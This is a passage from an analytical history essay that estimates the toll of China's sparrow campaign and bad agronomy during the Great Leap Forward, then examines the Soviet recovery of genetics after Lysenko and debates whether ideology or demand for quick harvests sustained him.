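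In 1959 insect outbreaks increased in the countryside, and insects stripped the leaves from trees in many large cities. That November Zhang Jinfu, the party secretary of the Academy of Sciences, sent Mao a report on what sparrows ate, with evidence from foreign research. This was a few months after the Lushan conference, when most people were keeping quiet about failures. Zhang's senior party position and his subject, birds, may have made the report safer to send. Mao read it and had it circulated among the academy's scientists. In March 1960 he decided to stop the killing of sparrows and replace them with bedbugs on the list of pests. China then reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though Frank and colleagues could not find formal confirmation.

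In 1960 Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin was still praising the sparrow campaign, saying that people had eliminated most of the birds and that crop yields were growing steadily.

To estimate the damage, Frank and colleagues had to work out where sparrows had lived before 1958, because nobody had counted them. They used modern birdwatchers' records to infer what climate and soils sparrows prefer, then scored each Chinese county on how well it suited them. For harvests they used county gazetteers, local histories compiled decades later, when compilers no longer had a reason to inflate the figures. Their sample has 610 rural counties.

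They found that counties with high sparrow scores were not falling behind those with low scores before the campaign began in 1958, but did afterwards. A county one standard deviation higher on the sparrow score lost an extra 5.3 percent of its rice and 8.7 percent of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground where locusts cannot reach them, showed no such loss. The state did not lower procurement in the high-scoring counties until 1961, and took an even larger share of their grain in the meantime. In 1960, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 3.3 more deaths per thousand people, on top of an average death rate of 33.9 per thousand.

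Scaled up to the whole country, this comes to 1.95 million deaths and 27 million tonnes of rice and wheat over three years, or 19.6 percent of the output lost in the famine. The share ranges from 12.7 to 25.9 percent depending on the assumptions. An earlier draft of *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2024) put the share at 39.7 percent, with almost the same number of deaths.

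A moderate loss of predators can plausibly have such a large effect. In the standard model of predators and prey, a pest population *x* and a predator population *y* change according to

d*x*/d*t* = *rx* − *αxy*,

d*y*/d*t* = *βxy* − *Dy*,

where *r* is the pests' growth rate, *α* is how fast each predator eats them, and *β* and *D* govern the predators' births and deaths. In balance, the predators eat exactly as many pests as are born, which requires *y* = *r*/*α*. If a campaign removes a fifth of the predators, a fifth of the pests' growth goes unchecked, and *x* begins to grow at 0.2*r*. With *r* at about 1, the pests increase by around a fifth in the first period and continue from there until the predators recover. In simulations that removed between 1 and 20 percent of the predators, Frank and colleagues found that crop damage rose by as much as 40 percent. They regard these runs as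 an illustration, since nobody knows the right values for China in 1958.

The estimate of lost grain is more secure than the estimate of deaths. When Frank and colleagues pool the years 1958 to 1961, the link between the sparrow score and death rates is too noisy to distinguish from zero, and it nearly disappears once they account for how well each county suits particular crops. The effect is clear in 1960, and in a simpler comparison over the whole period, deaths were higher in counties above the median score than in those below it. Calculating the national totals also requires assuming that losses rise in proportion to the score and that a county with a score of zero lost nothing, which comparing counties cannot test.

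The score may also be based on the wrong species of sparrow. Frank and colleagues call the house sparrow the dominant species, but Salvador says the campaign nearly wiped out the tree sparrow, the common sparrow of Chinese villages. If Frank and colleagues based their score on house sparrows, it may be a poor guide to where people killed birds. Provinces with higher scores did report killing more sparrows per square kilometre, though the relationship is loose.

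The main results held up in checks for whether the score was picking up other parts of the Leap, including steel production, communal kitchens, political persecution and the slaughter of cattle. The checks did not cover planting density or ploughing depth. Scores tend to be higher in the north, so if officials there also forced peasants to dig deeper, the results may attribute some of the damage from deep ploughing to the killing of sparrows.

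### A rough limit for planting and ploughing

Nobody seems to have published a direct estimate of the grain or lives lost to close planting and deep ploughing. Making one is difficult because the records are unreliable. Officials reported deep ploughing on half of China's cultivated land, but the same officials also reported impossible harvests, and some work teams obeyed the planting orders only beside the road. A good study would need a measure of each county's exposure to these practices that, like the sparrow score, did not come from the people carrying out the orders.

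The other studies still allow a rough upper limit. Li and Yang attribute 61 percent of the fall in output to diverted resources and procurement. The other 39 percent has to cover the weather, the communal kitchens, poor incentives and the insects as well as the planting methods. If close planting and deep ploughing caused half of that, which is a generous assumption, they caused about a fifth of the whole fall. Kasahara and Li estimate that restoring the entire harvest would have prevented 46 percent of the excess deaths in 1960. A fifth of 46 percent is about 9 percent, or 2.7 million of 30 million deaths. This calculation treats deaths as proportional to lost grain and applies one year's result to the whole famine, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

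The timing suggests a lower number. The government in effect suspended both methods during 1959, and the harvest then fell by another 26 million tonnes in 1960. Fields with subsoil on top might have kept yielding badly for a few years, but close planting could reduce the harvest only in years when it was used. Most of the damage should therefore have come in the 1959 harvest, which was 30 million tonnes below that of 1958. Compared with the 1958 harvest, the total shortfall over the three years was 138 million tonnes. Even if the two methods caused a third of the 1959 fall, or 10 million tonnes, they would account for only about 7 percent of that total.

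Close planting also wasted seed, a loss that harvest figures do not show. As a hypothetical example, sowing an extra 150 kilograms per hectare on 20 million hectares would have used 3 million tonnes of edible grain, more than the increase in China's grain exports between 1957 and 1959. The true amount is unknown, but some people must have gone hungry in the spring because their commune had sown grain they could have eaten.

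Close planting and deep ploughing therefore seem more likely to have killed one or two million people than five million. Including deaths from the campaign to kill sparrows, bad agronomy might have directly killed two to four million people, about a tenth of the famine's victims.

### Why the shares do not add up

This tenth can't be added to the shares for quotas, exports and weather to work out how much of the famine remains unexplained. In Kasahara and Li's results, restoring the 1957 harvest prevents 46 percent of the deaths and restoring the 1957 procurement rates prevents 60 percent, which already adds up to 106 percent.

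A hypothetical village harvests 300 kilograms of grain per person and delivers 60 to the state, leaving 240. People begin to die when less than 190 remains. If insects and bad planting reduce the harvest to 260, the village still has 200 and survives. It also has 200 if the harvest is normal but the state takes 100. If both happen, only 160 remains and people starve. Restoring either the normal harvest or the old quota would prevent every death, so an economist could correctly attribute 100 percent of the deaths to the poor harvest or 100 percent to procurement.

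Most of the two million deaths in the sparrow estimate would also appear in a count of deaths from procurement, because Frank and colleagues think it unlikely that losing the birds would have killed so many people without the procurement rules. Some categories also contain others, since exports were one reason the state procured so much and bad weather was one reason the harvest fell.

False beliefs about yield complicate the accounts further, because they did harm mostly through policies that economists count as separate causes. Planners who thought harvests had doubled took more grain, sowed less land and sent farm workers to make steel. In An and colleagues' model, the government does all this because it wrongly expects collective farming to raise productivity enormously. They add that the wild yield claims of 1958 seemed to confirm this expectation. The 61 percent that Li and Yang attribute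 to diverted resources and procurement is therefore partly due to false beliefs about how much a field can produce.

Lysenko's idea that plants of one species do not compete may have done more harm by making false harvest figures believable than by damaging crops. Officials who believed that ten times as many plants could give ten times as much grain had less reason to doubt a claim of 453 tonnes of rice from one hectare, which anyone who understood crowding would have known was impossible. It is impossible to say how many officials accepted the figures for this reason and how many found it safer not to question them.

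False yield reports cannot have caused the whole rise in procurement rates, because Mao knew by April 1959 that many of them were false, and the state still took a record share of the harvest that autumn. Even if they had caused the whole rise, Kasahara and Li's result implies that they would have caused at most 60 percent of the excess deaths in 1960.

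## The return of genetics after 1964

Soviet biologists needed sixteen years to undo the August 1948 ban on genetics. Mao called off the killing of sparrows after about two years, once he had read a report on what the birds ate. The Soviet biologists' evidence was at least as good, but only the party leader could end Lysenko's protection, and neither Stalin nor Khrushchev ever agreed to hear their case in person.

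### What biologists could print

After Turbin's 1952 article, Sukachev opened both journals he edited to Lysenko's critics. *Botanicheskii zhurnal* alone printed 20 critical articles in 1953, according to Vladimir Aleksandrov's *Trudnye gody sovetskoi biologii* ("Difficult Years of Soviet Biology", 1993). Aleksandrov, a cytologist, took part in the dispute and despised Lysenko, but he wrote down events and conversations soon after they happened.

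Some of the articles reported proper tests. Lysenko had based his claim that grafting changes heredity partly on six odd tomato seedlings. Hans Stubbe, the president of East Germany's agricultural academy, tested the claim on many thousands of tomato plants and found no case in which seedlings inherited a trait acquired through grafting. The botanist Dmitrii Lebedev described Stubbe's results to Soviet readers in 1955.

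For a few months in 1954 the critics seemed to be winning. Dmitriev, a member of Lysenko's institute, had received a doctorate with Lysenko's support for a thesis arguing that crops produce their own weeds, for example that oats produce wild oats. The botanist Sergei Stankov protested in *Pravda*, and the degree committee reversed its decision. But Aleksandrov explains that Khrushchev had ordered *Pravda* to print the protest because of an old quarrel with Dmitriev, a former planning official, and not because of his opinion of Lysenko's biology.

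That summer Khrushchev toured Lysenko's farm at Gorki Leninskie. Lysenko showed him fields treated with a mixture of organic and mineral fertilizers, and Khrushchev was still describing the "striking results" in speeches three years later. A visitor could see that the crops were good, but not whether the mixture had helped. Criticism of Lysenko soon disappeared from the party's newspapers.

### The Letter of Three Hundred

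Individual complaints had achieved nothing. In 1954 the geneticist Vladimir Efroimson wrote from a labour camp to ask the chief prosecutor to let him testify about damage to farming across the country. After his release he delivered 140 pages of evidence, and the prosecutor's office replied that it saw no crime in what Lysenko had done.

In 1955 Lebedev, Aleksandrov and the geneticist Iurii Olenov tried sending a joint letter to the party leadership. Soviet citizens often signed collective letters in support of a policy, but officials were likely to suspect organized opposition behind a collective complaint. The three men therefore began with the director of a botanical institute and the party secretary of a zoological one, whose signatures reassured others, and they collected 297 signatures in all. Another 24 scientists, among them the physicists Petr Kapitsa, Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Andrei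 Sakharov, added a statement of support, and 13 mathematicians sent their own. The protest became known as the Letter of Three Hundred.

The main letter filled 21 typed pages. Part of its case was economic. It cited American figures according to which hybrid maize had within a few years earned enough to cover the cost of developing the atomic bomb. The letter also made six demands. It called on the party to declare that Lysenko's report of August 1948 expressed only his personal views, and to restore genetics in research and teaching. It also asked for new specialists, new heads for three scientific bodies, and changes to the editorial boards of journals.

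By Aleksandrov's count, the letter affected only two of the six points. Lysenko gave up the presidency of VASKhNIL in 1956, but his successor was Pavel Lobanov, the official who had chaired the August session. The change at the Academy of Sciences did more good. The biochemist Vladimir Engel'gardt, who had never collaborated with Lysenko, replaced Aleksandr Oparin as head of biology there. Oparin had obstructed plans for a genetics laboratory.

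### Geneticists among the physicists

The physicists who signed also gave geneticists space in their institutes. The state needed their bombs and reactors, and radiation causes mutations, so they could present genetics as a matter of defence. Hiroshi Ichikawa traces their campaign through the Academy's archives in *Against the Lysenkoites' Hegemony*. In October 1956 five leading physicists tried to postpone the re-election of the Academy's president because he had not yet set up an institute for the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin. The following March, Kapitsa told the Academy's governing board that "the future war would be decided by biologists", since only they could say what a nuclear war would do to living things.

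Dubinin got a laboratory of radiation genetics in 1956, and in 1957 the Academy made him director of a new Institute of Cytology and Genetics at Novosibirsk. Rapoport, the only one of the eight defenders of genetics in 1948 who never recanted, began producing wheat mutations at the Institute of Chemical Physics in 1958. Alikhanian, who had promised to reform himself and his students, opened a genetics laboratory at the Institute of Atomic Energy the same year. The physicists there called their growing biology section the "radiobiological department" to protect it, and its members dropped "radio" from the name in 1970.

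Khrushchev could still act against people outside these shelters. He had said that results in the fields, not scientists, should settle the dispute over Lysenko. In August 1958 Lebedev replied in an unsigned editorial in *Botanicheskii zhurnal* that they already had. He asked on how many hectares farms still used vernalization, and pointed out that even experimental stations had stopped working with branching wheat. That December Khrushchev told the Central Committee to replace the journal's editors with "real Michurinists". Only two of the 21 board members remained in January. Biologists could still write about genes and chromosomes, but could no longer publish refutations of Lysenko.

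In January 1959 a party commission that included several of Lysenko's leading supporters visited Novosibirsk. They complained that the institute left biology to a single school of thought, though they had spent ten years enforcing one themselves. Khrushchev attacked Dubinin by name in June, and Dubinin resigned the following January. His institute survived. Ichikawa emphasizes that it answered to the Academy's Siberian branch, whose leaders used their considerable independence from Moscow to deflect Lysenko's allies.

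For several years the government funded both genetics and work that denied it. In 1961 a ministry cancelled a genetics conference three days before it was due to open, with 211 papers on the programme. In a January 1963 decree, the party and government praised the creation of new varieties by grafting and also ordered genetics textbooks "at the modern level of science".

### From the Academy vote to Khrushchev's fall

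The Academy of Sciences elected its members by secret ballot, which gave scientists a rare chance to defy officials anonymously. In June 1964 its members considered Nikolai Nuzhdin for full membership. He was Lysenko's closest ally in the Academy and had told a conference in 1957 that the gene contradicted a materialist view of nature. Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, spoke against him. He blamed Lysenko and his allies for "the shameful backwardness of Soviet biology" and for the dismissal, arrest and even death of many genuine scientists. The members rejected Nuzhdin by a large majority.

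The vote denied Lysenko an ally but did not change policy. In August the president of VASKhNIL, Mikhail Ol'shanskii, attacked Zhores Medvedev in the farming newspaper *Sel'skaia zhizn'*. Medvedev had lost his job for writing a history of Lysenko's campaign. On 2 October the same paper condemned the first Soviet genetics textbook in 25 years. On 14 October the Central Committee removed Khrushchev, and his support for Lysenko was one of the charges against him. About a week later, although nobody had discovered anything decisive about heredity since 2 October, *Sel'skaia zhizn'* printed a long article by Rapoport on how geneticists used mutations to obtain better organisms.

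### The cows at Gorki Leninskie

In January 1965 the Academy of Sciences sent a commission to the farm that had impressed Khrushchev. Its members, led by the agricultural specialist A. I. Tulupnikov, spent six weeks examining the crops, the fertilizer experiments, the herd and its feed. Their report contained 30 tables, and the Academy published it that November with Lysenko's reply.

Lysenko's best-known project there was a herd that gave unusually rich milk. He had crossed large dairy cows with bulls of the Jersey breed, which is small but gives milk high in fat. Khrushchev had told farmers about crossbred cows whose milk contained 6 percent fat. The inspectors found that the herd's milk had become much fatter since the crossing began, but the cows gave far less of it and less meat. They also ate a great deal for what they produced.

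A farm can easily lose by such an exchange. A cow that gives 5,000 kilograms of milk a year with 3.5 percent fat produces 175 kilograms of butterfat. If her crossbred replacement gives 3,400 kilograms with 5 percent fat, the percentage looks much better, but the farm gets only 170 kilograms of butterfat and about a third less milk.

Lysenko also claimed that his bulls' daughters would produce rich milk however little Jersey ancestry the bulls had, so farms elsewhere were using them to improve their herds. According to standard genetics, however, milk fat should fall with each further cross with ordinary cattle, because many genes influence it and each cross halves the Jersey share. If Jerseys average 6 percent fat and local cows 3.5, half-Jersey cows should average about 4.75, quarter-Jersey cows 4.1 and one-eighth-Jersey cows 3.8. The investigation did not support Lysenko's claim, and the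 Academy, VASKhNIL and the agriculture ministry jointly barred breeding farms from using his crossbred bulls.

The fertilizer trials broke what the commission called the elementary rules of field experiments, and it found no data showing that the mixtures paid for themselves. Yields of several major crops had stagnated or fallen.

Comparing a herd with its own past is a fairly weak test, because feed or care may have changed. A herd of uncrossed cows kept on the same feed would have been a better comparison. But the falls were large, and nobody needed to know genetics to see them. An inspector with access to the farm could have made much the same comparison years earlier, if anyone had been allowed to send one.

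Lysenko called the report slander and refused to attend the meeting that discussed it on 2 September 1965. All nine speakers backed the commission, including the zoologist Boris Bykhovskii, who a year earlier had condemned a popular article on genetics as harmful to Soviet science. As in 1948, unanimity was a poor guide to private opinion, but this time readers could also judge the case from the commission's tables and Lysenko's reply.

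### An incomplete recovery

Lysenko lost the Institute of Genetics in 1965 but kept his position at Gorki Leninskie. The Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, had planned to go further and hold a meeting at which the Academy would formally repudiate the August session. The plant physiologist Andrei Kursanov wrote a 50-page report for the meeting, but the Central Committee prohibited it from taking place, and Kursanov could not get the report published.

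Lobanov became president of VASKhNIL again in 1965 and stayed until 1978. Borinskaya and colleagues write that Lysenko's followers also continued to run departments in agricultural colleges, where they trained new supporters. According to Aleksandrov, Lysenko's followers had been hard to remove even in the 1950s. Officials had ignored the rules when dismissing geneticists, but they insisted on the rules when someone proposed dismissing the replacements, and called such proposals revenge. Reformers therefore had to create new laboratories and posts and leave most of the old ones as they were.

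Genetics teaching recovered slowly because so few people could do it. The historian of science Robert Young, who met former biologists in the Soviet Union in 1971, reports in *Getting Started on Lysenkoism* (1978) that no genetics textbook was published there between 1938 and the early 1960s and that generations of medical students learned no genetics at all. Mikhail Lobashev of Leningrad University ended the gap in 1963 with a textbook that had a print run of about 10,000 copies and sold out at once. Many provincial lecturers had sincerely believed what they taught, and the cancelled meeting would have been the clearest way to tell them it was wrong.

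A tacit ban on public criticism of Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s, nearly a decade after his death in 1976. *Pravda* finally printed a slightly shortened version of the Letter of Three Hundred in January 1989.

### What it cost Soviet farming

The Marxist biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins did not defend Lysenko's science, but they doubted that he had done much damage to Soviet harvests. In *The Problem of Lysenkoism* (1976), they compared wheat yields and, according to Young's summary, found no sign that Lysenkoism had reduced them. But they cited an estimate that planting trees in clusters had wasted a billion roubles.

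Lysenko was responsible for only part of the Soviet Union's food shortages. Collectivization and low grain prices had done great harm before he had any power. Farms dropped most of his methods once they failed, and breeders such as Luk'ianenko kept producing good wheat while praising him.

But a considerable loss can be hard to detect in national yields. If weather makes yields vary around their trend with a standard deviation of 15 percent, the difference between two ten-year averages has a standard deviation of nearly 7 percent, so a real loss of 5 percent could easily be missed. More tractors and fertilizer can also raise yields even while bad science keeps them lower than they could have been.

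Maize is a better crop than wheat for looking at the damage Lysenko did, because by the 1930s American breeders had a method for it that depended directly on genetics. They pollinated maize plants with their own pollen for several generations, which produced uniform but weak lines. Crossing two such lines gave vigorous offspring, and crossing the offspring of two different pairs gave enough seed to sell to farmers. Soviet breeders began similar work in the early 1930s on Vavilov's initiative, but Lysenko opposed the inbreeding it required, and his followers shut it down.

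Aleksandrov puts the gain from these hybrids at 25 to 30 percent. In January 1955 the Central Committee ordered farms to sow only hybrid maize within two or three years. The goal was sensible, but Lysenko urged farms to cross ordinary varieties without inbreeding them first. Aleksandrov says this did only harm. He probably exaggerates, since such crosses can be somewhat more vigorous than their parents, but they generally gain much less than good hybrids of inbred lines.

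A country harvesting 10 million tonnes of maize grain a year would lose up to 3 million tonnes a year from a delay. That is a lot of animal feed, but only 2 or 3 percent of a total grain harvest of, say, 120 million tonnes. Lewontin and Levins could therefore be right about wheat even if the geneticists were right that the ban caused very large losses.

The harm from lost training is harder to measure. Breeders who were not taught genetics in 1950 would otherwise have used it to develop new varieties in the 1960s and 1970s, and harvest statistics don't show what those varieties would have yielded.

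### Lysenko's new defenders

Since 2000 several Russian writers have tried to restore Lysenko's reputation. The vegetable breeder Petr Kononkov, a former student of his, published a book in 2014 with support from a Ministry of Culture programme. He portrays Lysenko as a patriot who saved the country from famine and calls geneticists traitors and charlatans. The entomologist Anatolii Shatalkin accepts that the August session was destructive, but blames party ideologists, British and American scientists and the US State Department.

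Zhivotovsky makes a more scientific case for Lysenko in his own 2014 book. He discusses Lysenko's mistakes as well as his achievements, and argues that Lysenko helped found the study of plant development in Russia and was a pioneer of epigenetics, the study of lasting changes in gene activity that leave the DNA sequence unchanged. As a biostatistician at Moscow's Institute of General Genetics, now named after Vavilov, Zhivotovsky had more standing than Kononkov, and Borinskaya and colleagues found his book the most shocking of the new defences.

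The reply to Zhivotovsky by Borinskaya and colleagues mainly concerns his account of history. He writes that geneticists of the 1920s thought genes determined every trait, while the environment merely supplied food and other needs. Borinskaya and colleagues answer that one of those geneticists, Muller, discovered in 1926 that X-rays cause mutations. They also object to Zhivotovsky's statement that geneticists "themselves contributed to what happened" in August 1948, and accuse him of ignoring facts and distorting quotations.

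Cold prepares winter wheat to flower by changing chemical marks around a gene, and defenders of Lysenko cite this epigenetic effect in his support. But Lysenko knew nothing of those marks, and he added to Gassner's work the false claim that the offspring inherit the change. Plants do sometimes pass on other marks, but these affect how genes work, and Lysenko denied that genes existed.

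## Ideology or the demand for quick harvests

Soviet leaders backed Lysenko, with interruptions, for more than thirty years, although his methods never produced the grain he promised. According to many Western accounts, the party preferred his biology to the evidence because it suited Marxism. Another explanation is that the government was impatient to end a food crisis, and Lysenko promised larger and faster results than other specialists did.

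### How Marxist was Lysenko's biology?

One piece of evidence for the ideological explanation is that Lysenko and his supporters argued in ideological terms. His report of August 1948 divided biology into two worlds with opposed ideologies, and his supporters called genetics "idealist", meaning that it replaced matter with something like a spirit. If plants passed on the traits they acquired, people could improve them permanently by improving their surroundings, which would have appealed to a party that meant to remake society within a generation. Sheehan (1978), in *Lysenko and Lysenkoism*, compares Stalin's belief that willpower could transform society with Lysenko's remark that to obtain a certain result, one must want precisely that result.

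In 1976, the French Marxist philosopher Dominique Lecourt focused on the theory that bourgeois and proletarian science are different. He thought the state had turned this theory into an official ideology, adding it to a farm policy that was already meant to solve the problem of the peasants through technique.

*Soviet Marxism and Biology* (Joravsky, 1963) weakened the case for ideology as the cause by reviewing what Marxists had written about biology. Marx and Engels mostly left technical questions to biologists. Karl Kautsky, the leading Marxist theorist after Engels, favoured a kind of Lamarckism, but he wrote that only scientific research could decide between Lamarck and Darwin. In the 1920s between fifty and a hundred Soviet biologists joined groups that discussed their science in the light of Marxism. Most leaned towards Lamarck at first. By the end of the decade most had accepted genetics,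 as biologists abroad had, and the official Marxist philosophers were ready to approve it.

Both Lamarckists and geneticists found Marxist arguments for their side. Lamarckists said their view freed workers from the past. Geneticists replied that stable heredity served workers better, because it explained how their abilities had survived generations of poverty. At a congress in 1930, the geneticists announced that Lamarckism conflicted with Marxism. According to Sheehan, their supporters included Prezent, who later became Lysenko's ideologist.

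Stalin then demanded a natural science unlike anything bourgeois professors taught. In March 1931 speakers at the Timiriazev Institute, a centre of Marxist biology, condemned both Lamarckism and genetics, but none could say what should replace them. The institute's 1933 anthology of Marx, Engels and Lenin on biology contained only one fragment, by Engels, that seemed to concern the inheritance of acquired traits, and the editors denied that he had taken a side in it. As late as October 1939, when Lysenko quoted Engels in his own support, the party philosopher Mark Mitin answered that even the Marxist classics contained obsolete ideas.

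Someone who had read all of Marx and Engels in 1930 could not have predicted which theory of heredity the party would enforce in 1948. Joravsky thinks ideology instead helped Lysenko because the party ranked "practice" above theory from 1930 on. Stalin was in charge of practice, so he alone could decide what Marxism required.

### A government in a hurry

The order of events suggests that officials adopted vernalization more to meet the demand for food than for ideological reasons. The government told farms to vernalize seed in 1931, before the treatment had much doctrine attached to it. Prezent joined Lysenko in 1932 according to Borinskaya and colleagues, or in 1934 according to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, and the two men did not present Michurinist biology as a theory of heredity until 1935.

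Young traces the hurry to 1927, when a war scare convinced Soviet leaders that they needed heavy industry quickly. They planned to pay for it by exporting grain. In May 1928 Stalin complained that although harvests had recovered to their pre-war level, only half as much grain was reaching the market. He blamed small farmers, who ate most of what they grew.

Scientists soon came under pressure to produce quick results. In 1931 a newspaper printed an attack on Vavilov by one of his subordinates, A. K. Kol, who advised him to stop collecting exotic plants and concentrate on those that farms could grow at once. In 1934 the government summoned Vavilov to explain why theory and practice had become separated in his academy. Lysenko, who was offering new varieties in two or three years rather than the breeders' four or five, said it was better to know less, as long as one knew what practice required.

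Lewontin and Levins, whose essay Young summarizes, add a social reason for officials to believe Lysenko. Most senior scientists in 1930 came from the educated middle class of the old empire, and many had opposed the Bolsheviks in 1917. An official who suspected them of stalling had no such doubts about Lysenko, a peasant's son. Lewontin and Levins were Marxists who used Marxist philosophy in their own research, so they had a reason to look outside that philosophy for the causes of Lysenko's rise. The biologist John Maynard Smith, a former Marxist, called Lysenko "the millstone round the neck of the dialectical biologist" in the London Review of Books. But their point about class suspicion does not depend on their politics. In 1935 Lysenko told a congress of collective farmers that a class enemy was an enemy whether he was a scientist or not, and Stalin called out, "Bravo, Comrade Lysenko,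 bravo."

Impatience for quick harvests explains why officials first listened to Lysenko, but it does not explain well why they kept listening. Vernalization had failed by 1935, and the branching wheat never came near the yield Lysenko had promised. A government that cared only about the harvest should have turned to the geneticists, who could point to hybrid maize that was already feeding American livestock.

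### Stalin's corrections

Stalin edited the typed draft of Lysenko's 1948 report by hand, and his changes give some idea of what he himself believed. On the night of 27 July, four days before the session opened, he spent about an hour explaining them to Lysenko, who kept the pages in his office for years to show visitors. In the early 1990s the historians Kirill Rossianov and Vladimir Esakov found the original in the party archive, and Medvedev summarizes what they published.

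Stalin edited Lysenko's 49-page report and crossed out a whole section on the false foundations of "bourgeois biology". Where Lysenko had written that all science is based on class, Stalin wrote in the margin, "Ha, ha, ha … and mathematics? And Darwin?" He removed the word "bourgeois" throughout, so that "bourgeois genetics" became "reactionary genetics". He also struck "Soviet" from the title, changing the stated subject from Soviet biology to biology in general.

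Stalin did not soften the claims about heredity. He asked, beside a passage criticizing other geneticists, why Weismann was missing, and Lysenko's team added twelve paragraphs attacking Weismann. Stalin also wrote a passage claiming that in the disputes of the early twentieth century the Lamarckians had been closer to the truth than Weismann's followers, who he said had abandoned science for mysticism.

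These changes are strong evidence against the idea that Lysenko won because Stalin believed in a separate proletarian science. Stalin laughed at that idea in private. Medvedev thinks Stalin had learned from the atomic bomb that foreign science worked. Stalin may also have wanted the doctrine to sound true for everyone, which it could hardly do if it was presented as the biology of one class in one country.

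The changes also show that Stalin cared about the theory itself, since none of those Medvedev describes concerns yields. In a 1906 essay, Stalin had written that neo-Lamarckism was replacing neo-Darwinism, and he took this as confirmation of a Marxist law of development. His opinion was therefore partly ideological, but many other Marxists had rejected it by 1930. Lysenko had not taken it from Stalin either, since according to Young, Lysenko was already abandoning natural selection before the essay was republished in 1946.

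The typescript cannot establish why Stalin first supported Lysenko, because Stalin was editing a speech meant to justify a decision he had made by May 1948 at the latest. It also provides no evidence about the officials who had promoted vernalization nearly twenty years earlier, when Lysenko had no theory of heredity that could have influenced them.

### Language, physics and the farm lobby

Kojevnikov (1998), in *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work*, argues that critics of the Soviet Union singled out Lysenko because his case fitted their idea of an ideological purge so well. Of the other disputes the party settled in those years, the one in linguistics fits that idea least. Nikolai Marr taught that language depends on class and that his own theory was the Marxist alternative to Western linguistics. His followers closely copied the 1948 session, even borrowing the title of Lysenko's report,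 and by the end of 1949 they had forced most of their opponents to recant.

In April 1950 Stalin met Arnold Chikobava, a Georgian linguist who openly opposed Marr, and asked him to write an article. *Pravda* printed it in May and began a weekly discussion of linguistics. In the seventh week Stalin published his own article, arguing that language has nothing to do with class and that Marr's school had suppressed its critics. Linguistics as practised in other countries became acceptable again. If the party had simply preferred whatever theory sounded most Marxist and least Western, Marr's followers would have won. The demand for food cannot explain the episode either, because linguistics had no bearing on the harvest.

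Physics offers limited evidence that Soviet leaders dropped ideology when they needed results. Borinskaya and colleagues believe the nuclear programme stopped the planned meeting against modern physics, which would fit that pattern, but Kojevnikov finds little support for their account in the archives. Physicists at Moscow University had pushed for the meeting to challenge better-placed rivals at the Academy of Sciences. It was due in March 1949, but the party secretariat postponed it indefinitely on the grounds that the organizers had not prepared properly. Kojevnikov attributes that decision to quiet manoeuvring by the propaganda official Dmitrii Shepilov, and perhaps by Sergei Vavilov.

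Kojevnikov himself argues that the party had given scientists its rituals of public debate and self-criticism, which rival groups used to fight over posts and theories. Lysenko used them skilfully. Although he was president of the agricultural academy, he complained to Stalin that he was the victim of a powerful official. He then presented his report to his own academy, where he had many supporters, and won before the Academy of Sciences could interfere.

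The sides taken in 1948 also count against the view that ideologists imposed Lysenko on practical men. The party's propaganda department, which was responsible for ideology, attacked him in April. His support came from agricultural bodies. In July the Politburo approved proposals from the agricultural academy, the ministries and the Central Committee's new agriculture department, including the appointment of more Michurinists to the academy.

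DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov attribute the timing to the Cold War. In 1945 the geneticist Anton Zhebrak asked British and American colleagues to open a "second front" against Lysenko, and their criticism impressed Soviet officials while the wartime alliance lasted. In 1947 the same foreign friendships became dangerous, and Lysenko exploited them. He had adjusted to diplomacy before, when he stopped calling genetics a fascist science in 1939 after the Soviet Union signed its pact with Nazi Germany. Marxist teaching on heredity did not change in 1939 or 1947.

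### The allied countries

Marxist ideology and the demand for more food cannot by themselves explain the success of Lysenko's biology, because both were present throughout the Soviet bloc and it fared differently from country to country. Hungarian scientists were openly criticizing it by 1953, it faded from the Polish press after 1956, and in Romania it lasted until the mid-1960s. In East Germany, Borinskaya and colleagues can name almost no supporters except Georg Schneider, who tried to show that axolotls, a kind of salamander, inherit acquired traits.

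Hans Stubbe, the academy president whose tomato experiments had contradicted Lysenko, was a strong defender of genetics in East Germany. East German scientists could also leave through Berlin until 1961, which probably made officials more careful with them. Both factors concern the scientists' bargaining power rather than doctrine or hunger.

In China, by contrast, officials enforced close planting two years after the ban on genetics had ended, so they did not need an official theory of heredity to impose a false farming method. They did have another kind of ideology, Mao's faith in mass effort.

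### Who chose Lysenko and who protected him

Officials plausibly chose Lysenko because they wanted quick gains, and ideology protected him when the gains did not appear. This combined explanation fits the 1930s fairly well. It also fits Stalin's behaviour in October 1947, when Lysenko wrote to him about the branching wheat and asked for support against geneticists. Stalin replied that Michurin's biology was the only scientific one, though the wheat was yielding far less than Lysenko had promised.

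But ideology had already influenced the choice. Officials in 1931 had competent advice to test vernalization first, but they were more willing to ignore it because the party had taught them to distrust old specialists and value practice above theory. The state followed Marx and Engels throughout, yet it funded genetics generously in the 1920s and accepted it again after 1964. The main change was in the rules about who could judge a scientific question.

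Lysenko's protection did not always come from ideology. In 1937 the police helped him more than any philosopher did. *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again* (Pollock, 2009) finds harsh criticism of Lysenko inside the Central Committee by Stalin's last years, as the party began to put more weight on scientific truth and less on party loyalty. This shift went further in almost every other field during the later 1950s, but Lysenko survived it because Khrushchev believed his promises about the harvest. In those years the demand for food protected him after ideological support for him had begun to weaken.

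His supporters usually made the two arguments together. The philosopher Beletsky (1948) complained that biologists at Moscow University had listened to about forty papers in a week without discussing either farm practice or the superiority of Soviet over bourgeois biology. In his letter of repentance to Stalin, printed as *Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee*, Yuri Zhdanov called the geneticists' theory religion in disguise and objected in the same sentence that it ruled out people changing plants and animals.

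Without the farm crisis, Lysenko would probably have remained a plant physiologist with some good ideas about cold and flowering. He could perhaps have risen without Marxist arguments about heredity, since the party's philosophers were still refusing to condemn genetics in 1939. He could hardly have lasted until 1964 if station directors had been able to publish bad results and keep their jobs.

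## Wrong target or wrong picture of the world

An invented village harvests 100 tonnes of grain and needs 70 to feed itself until the next harvest. Its government takes 30 percent of every harvest. Local officials have reported 200 tonnes, so the government takes 60 and leaves 40. A village in another country also harvests 100 tonnes and needs 70. Its government knows this but still takes 60 tonnes to sell abroad for machinery, which also leaves 40.

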